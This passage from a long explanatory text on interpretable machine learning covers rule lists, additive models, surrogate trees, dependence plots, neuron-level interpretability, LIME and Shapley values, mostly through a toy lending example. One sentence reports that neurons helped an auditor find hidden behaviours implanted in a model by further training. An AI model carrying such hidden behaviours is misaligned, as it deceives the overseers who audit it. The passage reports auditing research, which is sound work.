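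CORELS took under a minute to produce a list of rules from records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on these records are similar to those of COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, which uses more than 130 factors.

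Standard decision-tree algorithms also work greedily, choosing one split at a time. Newer programs for sparse trees search for the best whole tree, much as CORELS does for rule lists. Making small models accurate takes more computing time. Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

An additive model gives each input its own score and adds the scores up:

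total = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₘ(xₘ)

Each f is a curve that a person can look at, such as one showing how predicted risk changes with age. A leading version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which came out of Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). Training begins with flat curves. The program uses one input to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, then adds a fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times.

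Because the curves are only added together, they can't capture every pattern. Suppose a lender approved people who had either low debt or a long history, but not both. An additive model would give d points for low debt and h points for a long history, and approve anyone who scored at least t. To reject people with neither, t must be above zero. To approve people with only one, d and h must each be at least t. People with both then score at least 2t, so the model wrongly approves them. EBMs can handle this case by adding terms for pairs of inputs, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

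### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which relies on a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

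*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The original researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they judged the simpler model safer to use.

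An accuracy test would not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. Anyone could read the rule, but it took medical knowledge to recognise that it was dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia data, the asthma effect appeared again as a term they could inspect and remove. The model was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with.

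The case is a little weaker than people often suggest, because an engineer could have found the asthma effect in the neural network by submitting the same patient twice, with and without asthma. The researchers worried more about similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Checking each input separately would find some of these, but it could miss patterns that depend on several inputs together. In an additive model, an engineer can read the complete list of effects.

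### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects that surrogates misdescribe the models they imitate, and she also argues that black boxes make it hard to use information the model lacks. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge is supposed to consider separately. A judge who cannot see what is in the score may count a factor twice or wrongly assume that the score already includes it.

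Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of people will have at least one error on the form for a score that uses 130 entries, compared with about 3 per cent for a model that uses three.

Rudin calls it "a myth" that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, which is the usual defence of black boxes. She illustrates the belief with a much-copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. Her counterexample is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing faults in the data and fixing them, which is much harder with a black box.

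She makes two proposals for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban deploying a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stricter proposal so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model comes close. This is close to impossible to prove in general, since a failed search for such a model may only mean that someone searched badly. Any company could follow the milder rule, and it would expose the cases where the black box offers no gain in accuracy.

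Rudin acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist interpretable models. A firm can't easily charge for each use of a three-line rule list that anyone can copy, and good interpretable models take skill and time to build. Some also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become better borrowers. The loan model fails this test because Ana could get a loan by waiting for her history to lengthen, and she would be no more likely to repay.

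Other critics argue that a readable model can still be hard to understand. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the University of Magdeburg, summarises research that argues against ranking algorithms by their explainability. The researchers found that an algorithm specialists can interpret is not automatically explainable to its end users. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real public-policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. This supports Rudin on accuracy but weakens the assumption that anyone given a transparent model will understand it. It doesn't affect her point about truth, because a rule list shows the rule the model actually uses even when a reader struggles to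 follow it.

### What transparency costs in accuracy

On some problems, a transparent model performs almost as well as an opaque one. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM that screened for heart disease scored 0.8430, while the best opaque model, a large pretrained network, scored 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, and the network took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

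Broader comparisons are less flattering. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 datasets that they had picked by hand from 1,053, and found a clear gap. One of their measures is the percentage of a model's error that the best model on the same dataset would remove:

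(model's error − best error) ÷ model's error × 100

Lower is better. These are the averages after tuning, with each entry blending several versions of the same kind of model:

| Model | Share of error the best model would remove |
|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.4% |
| CatBoost (many trees) | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (many trees) | 8.3% |
| EBM (additive) | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 30.6% |

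For a yes/no problem, the error here is 1 minus the AUC. A gap of 14.4 per cent means that if an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, the best model would have one of about 0.914. Whether that matters depends on the decision, but a lender with a million customers might well care. The EBM still slightly outperformed the random forest, a standard black box, so a model isn't more accurate just because it is opaque. The gap between the EBM and the best model has probably widened since, because a newer pretrained network now beats every other model on this benchmark by a significant margin.

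The choice of transparent model matters at least as much. *XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost, a widely used black box built from many trees, with logistic regression and ordinary decision trees on seven datasets. It uses macro F1, which averages performance over the possible labels and has a maximum of 1. XGBoost beat the better of the two simple models by 0.015 on the datasets with the smallest gap and by 0.19 on the one with the largest, where it scored 0.638 to their 0.448. Rudin would object to this comparison, since she thinks it unfair to judge interpretable models by decision-tree methods from the 1980s.

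No single transparent method is a safe default. Billa and colleagues tested transparent methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting numbers. They found no stable ranking for classification, which includes loan decisions, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lender therefore has to try several methods on its own records and compare them with a black box.

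All these results concern tables whose columns mean something to people, such as income or age. Individual pixels in a photograph have no such meaning, so even a short rule about one pixel's brightness would be useless. Guidotti and colleagues note that the recognised interpretable models can't work directly on images or text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build in some interpretability, for example by having a network compare parts of an image with stored examples. She has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but the fields she names are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, where much of the data already comes in tables. No rule list or additive model is a comparable substitute for a system that writes free text.

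Outsiders like Ana and the regulator can't replace the model the lender used either. If the lender keeps it secret, they can only explain it from the outside.

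## Describing how the whole model behaves

A regulator who can't replace the lender's model can still describe how it behaves, by training a readable model to imitate it or by charting how its output changes when one input changes. The lender's engineer, who has the model's files, can also examine its internal parts.

### Readable copies

A global surrogate is a model that imitates the black box on every input. To build one, the explainer collects records, runs each through the black box and saves its output, then trains a decision tree or a set of rules on those outputs as if they were the correct labels. Guidotti and colleagues call this reverse engineering. The method doesn't use the true outcomes, so a regulator examining a lending model doesn't need to know who repaid.

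Suppose the regulator wants a single simple test that sums up the lender's policy. Four candidates tie for the highest fidelity:

| Surrogate: approve if... | Fidelity to the model | Accuracy on repayment | Where it differs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| income is steady | 7/8 | 6/8 | approves Ana |
| income is steady and debt is low | 7/8 | 8/8 | rejects Cleo |
| income is steady and history is long | 7/8 | 6/8 | rejects Ben |
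| at least two of the three inputs are favourable | 7/8 | 6/8 | approves people with low debt and a long history but no steady income |

These rules would give the regulator very different ideas of the lender. The rule in the top row approves Ana, so it can't explain why the model rejected her. The rule in the bottom row suggests that people can get a loan without a steady income, which never happens.

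"Steady income and low debt" predicts repayment more accurately than the model does, which is a serious defect for an auditor even though it makes this surrogate look like the best of the four. The surrogate is right every time, while the model scores 7/8 because it lends to Cleo. An auditor who studied the surrogate instead of the model would miss that mistake and conclude that the lender had a flawless policy.

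The tie also depends on all eight kinds of applicant being equally common. If only one applicant in 100 resembled Cleo, "steady income and low debt" would have a fidelity of 99 per cent but still be wrong about every applicant like her. A regulator therefore needs a list of the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree, as well as the fidelity score.

### How Trepan grows a tree

When a model has more inputs, nobody can check every kind of applicant, so the explainer has to choose which ones to submit to the model. Craven and Shavlik designed Trepan to make that choice as it builds its decision tree (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, 1996).

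Ordinary tree-learning programs divide the training records between two branches at each test, so they have to choose tests near the bottom of the tree using very few records. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets covers 303 heart patients. After three rounds of yes/no tests, the average branch would hold about 38 of them. A program that imitates a model can avoid this shortage by generating artificial patients and using the model to label them.

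Trepan works as follows:

1. It submits every training record to the neural network and replaces the record's true label with the network's answer.
2. It starts with a tree that has no tests and gives everyone the same label. From then on, it always extends the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all records that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
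3. Before choosing a test for that branch, it gathers at least 1,000 records that would arrive there. If the training data has too few, it invents the rest by drawing a random value for each input, within the limits set by the tests higher up.
4. It finds the single yes/no test that best separates the network's labels, then tries to improve the test by adding conditions.
5. It submits more invented records for each new branch. If it is 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the records there get the same label, it stops extending that branch.
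6. It finishes when no branch needs extending or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

The formula in step 2 finds the branch with the most disagreements between the tree and the model. Suppose Trepan is imitating the loan model and its tree has so far split applicants only by whether their income is steady. Half of all applicants have unsteady incomes. The tree and the model both reject all of them, so that branch scores 1/2 × 0 = 0. The other half have steady incomes. The tree approves them all, but the model approves only three-quarters of them, so that branch scores 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Trepan would extend the steady-income branch. The scores of all the branches add up to the share of applicants on whom the tree and the model disagree.

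The improved tests in step 4 have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". In the steady-income branch, Trepan might begin with "debt is low". It can then add a condition and either leave m unchanged or raise it by one. Adding "history is long" and leaving m at 1 gives "at least one of low debt and long history", which separates approvals from rejections perfectly. The tree now needs only two tests to match the loan model on every applicant, while a tree limited to one input per test would need three.

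Craven and Shavlik tried Trepan on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard tree-learning program that they trained on the true labels:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts a gene's activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
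| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A program can learn more from a network's answers than from the true labels because the network can label as many examples as the program needs. Guidotti and colleagues describe a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which trees that learned from both the original data and a network's answers were significantly more accurate than trees that learned from the original data alone.

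The promoter results also show why accuracy can't be used as a measure of fidelity. Trepan's tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the predictions of the network it was supposed to describe. It differed from the network on about one DNA sequence in seven.

Trepan's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's, but each test could contain more conditions. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan used an average of 10 tests and C4.5 used 155. If each condition is counted separately, Trepan used 36 and C4.5 used 155. For promoters, the same count is 23.8 for Trepan and 11.2 for C4.5. The networks were tiny by current standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so these results don't show that a 15-test tree could describe a modern network.

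Trepan's invented records can also cause problems. Trepan draws each input separately, within the limits set by the tests higher up the tree, so it might invent a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The network was not trained on anyone like that, so its output may be meaningless, but Trepan will still use it to choose a test. Guidotti and colleagues raise a similar concern about images and text, where changes too small for people to notice can make a network give a different label. They argue that methods for such data should, in theory, avoid completely random changes.

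### Taking rules out of the model

Trepan works on any classifier, but Bodria and colleagues list it in their table as specific to one kind of model. A reader who relied on the table could wrongly rule it out.

Other methods start from the model's internals. For example, inTrees collects rules from the trees in a random forest, measures and prunes them, and selects a small set. Chipman and colleagues noticed that many trees in a forest differ by only a few tests. They grouped similar trees and presented a typical one from each group.

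Rule extraction is harder for neural networks. Some early methods treated each internal unit as an on/off switch, then searched for combinations of inputs that would turn it on. Craven and Shavlik object that units don't always behave like switches, and that these methods typically produce too many rules for anyone to understand.

Using the internals helps because the rules are drawn from the model's own computation. If a forest contains the test "debt is low", it uses debt, whereas a surrogate trained only on the forest's answers might test another input that correlates with debt. But a few rules selected from thousands still only approximate the forest, so the explainer has to measure their fidelity, as with any other surrogate.

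### Charting one input at a time

An explainer can avoid training a surrogate by plotting the black box's own outputs. A partial dependence plot shows the average output when every record has the same value for one input. For input j and value v, the height of the plot is

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ b(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Here n is the number of records, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ is record i without its value for input j. The explainer sets input j to v in every record, keeps the other inputs unchanged, runs the altered records through the black box b and averages the outputs. The explainer then repeats this for other values of v.

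For debt in the loan model, there are four combinations of the other inputs to average over:

| Income | Credit history | Decision with high debt | Decision with low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsteady | short | reject | reject |
| unsteady | long | reject | reject |
| steady | short | reject (Ana) | approve (Ben) |
| steady | long | approve (Cleo) | approve |
| **Average approval** | | **1/4** | **1/2** |

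The plot rises from 1/4 to 1/2 because low debt decides the outcome in one of the four rows, where income is steady and history is short. It makes no difference in the other three. An engineer who saw only the plot might think that low debt gives every applicant a somewhat better chance.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, draw a separate curve for each record instead of only the average. In the plot for debt, the engineer would see three flat lines and one that jumps from 0 to 1.

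Averaging can also hide an effect completely. The lender from the previous section approves people with either low debt or a long history, but not both. Half of its applicants get a loan whether debt is set to high or low, but with high debt it's those with a long history, and with low debt it's those with a short one. The partial dependence plot is therefore flat, although changing the debt entry would reverse every decision. The effect is visible on an ICE plot, where half the lines go up and half go down.

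Plotting two inputs together shows how their effects combine. In the original loan model, average approval is 0 for people with high debt and a short history. It rises to 1/2 if debt is low, if history is long, or if both are true. The engineer can see that either improvement alone gives the full increase, whereas having both would bring approval to 1 if their effects simply added up. This works well for two inputs, but 30 inputs form 435 pairs, and some patterns involve three or more inputs.

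Partial dependence uses the model's own predictions, so it doesn't rely on an imitation of the model that could be wrong, and it works on any model that the explainer can query. It also separates an input's effect from the effects of other inputs that tend to vary with it. If people with long credit histories usually have low debt, comparing their approval rates with other people's would attribute some of the effect of low debt to credit history. Partial dependence avoids this by changing only the credit history and keeping each person's other entries the same.

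### Applicants who could not exist

Changing one entry and keeping the rest can produce the same impossible people that Trepan invents. Suppose another lender's model approves anyone with at least ten years of credit history, but rejects any form on which the history began before the applicant turned 18, as a sign of fraud. It has four real applicants:

| Age | Years of credit history | Decision |
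|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | reject |
| 40 | 15 | approve |
| 50 | 25 | approve |
| 60 | 35 | approve |

To find the partial dependence at 35 years, the explainer gives all four applicants a 35-year history, even though the 30-year-old's would then have begun five years before birth. The model rejects everyone except the 60-year-old, so average approval is 25 per cent. The full plot shows average approval of 0 per cent at 5 years, 75 per cent at 15, 50 per cent at 25 and 25 per cent at 35. It suggests that a very long history hurts an applicant's chances, but the model approved the real applicant with the longest history.

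ICE plots don't remove the problem, since they use the same altered records. Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce it by making only small changes. The explainer divides the input's range into intervals. For each interval, the explainer takes only the people whose real value lies inside it, moves them from its lower edge to its upper edge, and averages the change in output:

effect of interval k = average of [b(upper edge, other inputs) − b(lower edge, other inputs)]

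The height of the ALE curve at any feature value is the sum of the effects of the intervals up to that value. Explainers usually shift the curve so that its average is zero, which leaves its shape unchanged.

With ten-year intervals, only the 30-year-old has a history between 0 and 10 years. The model rejects this applicant with no history and approves them with ten years, so the curve rises by 1. It approves the 40-year-old with either 10 or 20 years, so the curve stays flat over that interval, as it does over the two older applicants' intervals. The ALE plot correctly shows that having ten years of history matters and that more does no harm to people who could really have it.

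How well the remedy works depends on the width of the intervals. A single interval from 0 to 40 years would bring back all the impossible applicants, while very narrow intervals may contain too few people for a reliable average. A yes/no input has just one interval, which contains everyone, so for debt in the loan model ALE gives the same rise of 1/4 as partial dependence and offers no protection against impossible applicants.

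An ALE curve doesn't show how the prediction for one person would change either, because each part of the curve is based on different people. The curve is flat between 10 and 40 years of history, yet the model would reject a 40-year-old who claimed 35. ALE also averages within each interval, so opposite effects can still cancel out.

None of these plots shows what affects repayment. In the original loan model, the partial dependence plot for credit history is identical to the one for debt. A plot can also only cover the model's inputs, so nobody could have plotted how Franglen's admissions program responded to race, which it inferred from other entries. Guidotti and colleagues point to a method by Adler and colleagues for auditing this kind of indirect influence. It obscures the inputs one after another and plots how the model's accuracy changes.

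### Reading the neurons

A researcher who has a neural network's files can look at its neurons, the simple units that make it up. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, called its activation, and passes that on. To find out what a neuron does, the researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and guesses its role from what they have in common. The researcher then tests the guess by switching the neuron off and seeing how the output changes.

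Guidotti and colleagues included this in their survey as a form of inspection. They cite Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 found a neuron in a text-processing network that could by itself tell positive from negative writing about as well as strong competing methods.

Most neurons didn't seem to respond to a single concept. A well-known one in an image classifier responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a larger number of features, which they hoped would be easier to interpret. The second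 model only approximates the network, so explanations based on it can be wrong, as with any surrogate.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that he and others had misread the classic examples of superposition, which he had helped to publish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons had counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

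This jump comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a broader idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that has grown, though a stricter judge might count two. He says that the percentage depends on where one draws that line and whether one includes weak activations, and that nobody should treat it as precise.

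Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only if its effect on the output is ignored. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

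A correct description of a neuron should predict when the neuron will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a second language model. Using a neuron's description, the second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation word by word. Replacing the real activations with these estimates repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

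Even if every neuron had a clear label, a reader would have many labels to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each word or word fragment in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A reader would also have to know how those neurons work together.

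Sceptics think the evidence does not yet justify the recent optimism. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

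Neurons can be useful before anyone understands a whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. The long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on practical research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of a model's unwanted behaviour.

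## Explaining one decision by scoring its inputs

A popular way to explain a single decision, such as Ana's rejection, is an attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. The score is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In the loan model, approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0.

An attribution always compares Ana with something else, but the scores are rarely labelled with what that is. LIME compares her with altered copies of her own data, Shapley values compare her with the average applicant, and integrated gradients compares her with one applicant the explainer chooses. These methods can therefore give her different scores even when all the calculations are correct.

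### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It relies on the hope that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole behaves simply near any one case. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near that case and presents the weights as the explanation. It works as follows:

1. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
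2. It makes thousands of copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, it greys out the missing superpixels.
3. It runs every copy through the black box and saves the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It chooses a small number of parts, K, and finds the weighted sum of those parts that best matches the saved outputs.

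If x is the original, z is a copy and d is the distance between them, the weight of the copy is

π(z) = exp(−d² / σ²)

The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only the closest copies matter. LIME then looks for the weighted sum g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × [b(z) − g(z)]²

among those that use at most K parts. Checking every possible set of K parts would take too long, so LIME first picks a set with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks unhelpful weights to zero, and then fits the weights for that set. On a laptop in 2016, this took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a photograph and a large neural network.

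With Ana's form, the explainer can change entries instead of removing them. Only eight versions of the form exist, so there is no need to sample. Suppose that d² is the number of entries that differ from Ana's. If σ is so large that all eight versions count equally, the best fit is

g = −1/4 + 3/4 × I + 1/4 × D + 1/4 × H

If only Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one entry count, the best fit is g = D + H, so the weights are 0, 1 and 1. Widths in between give weights in between:

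| Width of the neighbourhood | Steady income | Low debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and her three one-change neighbours only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| σ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| σ = 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All eight applicants equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The narrowest fit agrees with the earlier test that changed one entry on Ana's form at a time, in which her income made no difference. In the widest fit, income matters three times as much as either of the other inputs, which fairly describes the lender's applicants in general but is misleading about Ana. The ranking flips at a width of about 1.07, and the data alone don't determine whether to choose a width above or below that.

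A neighbourhood can also be too narrow. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns more than £30,000, and an applicant earns £12,000. All the copies with incomes near £12,000 are also rejected, so a narrow fit gives income a weight of zero, even though income is the only reason for the rejection. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) objects that LIME can't guarantee that the region it explores will reach beyond the flat part of the model.

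Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge two other limits. First, the parts may not be able to capture what the model does. If a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't reveal that it relies on the tint of the whole picture. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will match it. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the copies and report that number with the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues criticize LIME for requiring users to first turn every kind of data into present-or-absent parts, a format that LIME's makers merely claim people can interpret.

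The copies are random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Bodria and colleagues fixed the random seed in their experiments so that others could reproduce them. They also list many variants of LIME, including DLIME, which replaces the random copies with real neighbours from the training data, and QLIME, which fits a quadratic formula instead of a weighted sum. A quadratic formula could help with the loan model because it can multiply inputs together, which lets it represent "either low debt or a long history" exactly, as D + H − DH.

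### The husky-and-wolf study

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows what such an explanation can reveal about a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. The classifier correctly sorted 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. But LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheist group. On web pages about the same two subjects, which had no such headers, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

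They then tested whether people would notice this kind of flaw, using their classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The two mislabelled photographs showed a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards the label.

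| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group. Everyone saw the photographs twice, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. Before seeing any explanations, almost half already suspected the snow, and 17 of the 27 distrusted the classifier. The flaw was also very easy to see, since snow is obviously not part of a wolf. The students would have had a harder time if the classifier had relied on the shade of the fur.

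### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. To apply it to a model, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of this method.

The calculation needs a value v(S) for every coalition S, meaning every subset of the inputs. This value is the average output of the model for someone about whom the explainer knows only the inputs in S. With all eight kinds of applicant equally common, these are the values for Ana:

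| What the explainer knows about Ana | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 |
| I (steady income) | 3/4 |
| D (high debt) | 1/4 |
| H (short history) | 1/4 |
| I and D | 1/2 |
| I and H | 1/2 |
| D and H | 0 |
| all three | 0 |

The explainer reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one moves the average. The order matters. If Ana's debt comes first, it lowers the average from 3/8 to 1/4, but if it comes last, it lowers it from 1/2 to 0. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all the possible orders:

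| Order | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| income, history, debt | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, history | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| history, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| debt, history, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| history, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The general formula for input i, with n inputs in total, gives the same result without listing the orders:

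φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Ana's scores add up to −3/8, which is her output of 0 minus the average output of 3/8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, meaning that the scores and the average output must add up to the model's output. They also require missingness, which means that an input absent from the case scores zero. Their third requirement, consistency, means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's widest fit lacks local accuracy,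 since it gives Ana an output of −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, while the model gives her 0.

The proof shows how to divide the credit once the coalition values are fixed, but not that dividing credit is the right way to explain a decision. Suppose a stricter lender approves only people with steady income, low debt and a long history. Ana's scores would be +1/24 for income and −1/12 each for debt and history. The signs and the tie are the same as before, so they don't reveal that this lender would require her to fix both her debt and her history.

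Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In the other, three men earned money based on the best score any of them achieved. The most common answers, from 30 people in the first task and 52 in the second, were much closer to Shapley values than to the results of LIME or DeepLIFT, a rival method. This is some evidence that Shapley values seem fair to people who already know the rule, but Ana wants an explanation because she doesn't know it.

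The exact calculation is affordable only for small models, because n inputs have 2ⁿ coalitions. Kernel SHAP, a method from the same paper, estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum, but it gives a coalition with s of the n inputs the weight

(n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size s) × s × (n − s) ]

With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME gives most weight to copies that resemble the original, but this formula gives coalitions that keep almost none of the original's inputs as much weight as those that keep almost all of them. The calculation is simpler for some models. If the model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average.

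### Filling in what the explainer doesn't know

To find a coalition's value, the explainer has to fill in the unknown inputs. Conditional Shapley values take them from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. Interventional Shapley values take them from randomly chosen people, whether or not the resulting combination makes sense. The two methods give the same values when the inputs are independent, as they are for the loan model, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that inputs in real data are seldom independent.

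The choice can decide whether an explanation blames an input that the model doesn't have. Take again the case where applicants have a long credit history exactly when they are over 40, as half of them are. The explainer includes age in the list of inputs, although the model ignores it:

| Type of Shapley value | Income | Debt | History | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +20/96 | −28/96 | −28/96 | 0 |
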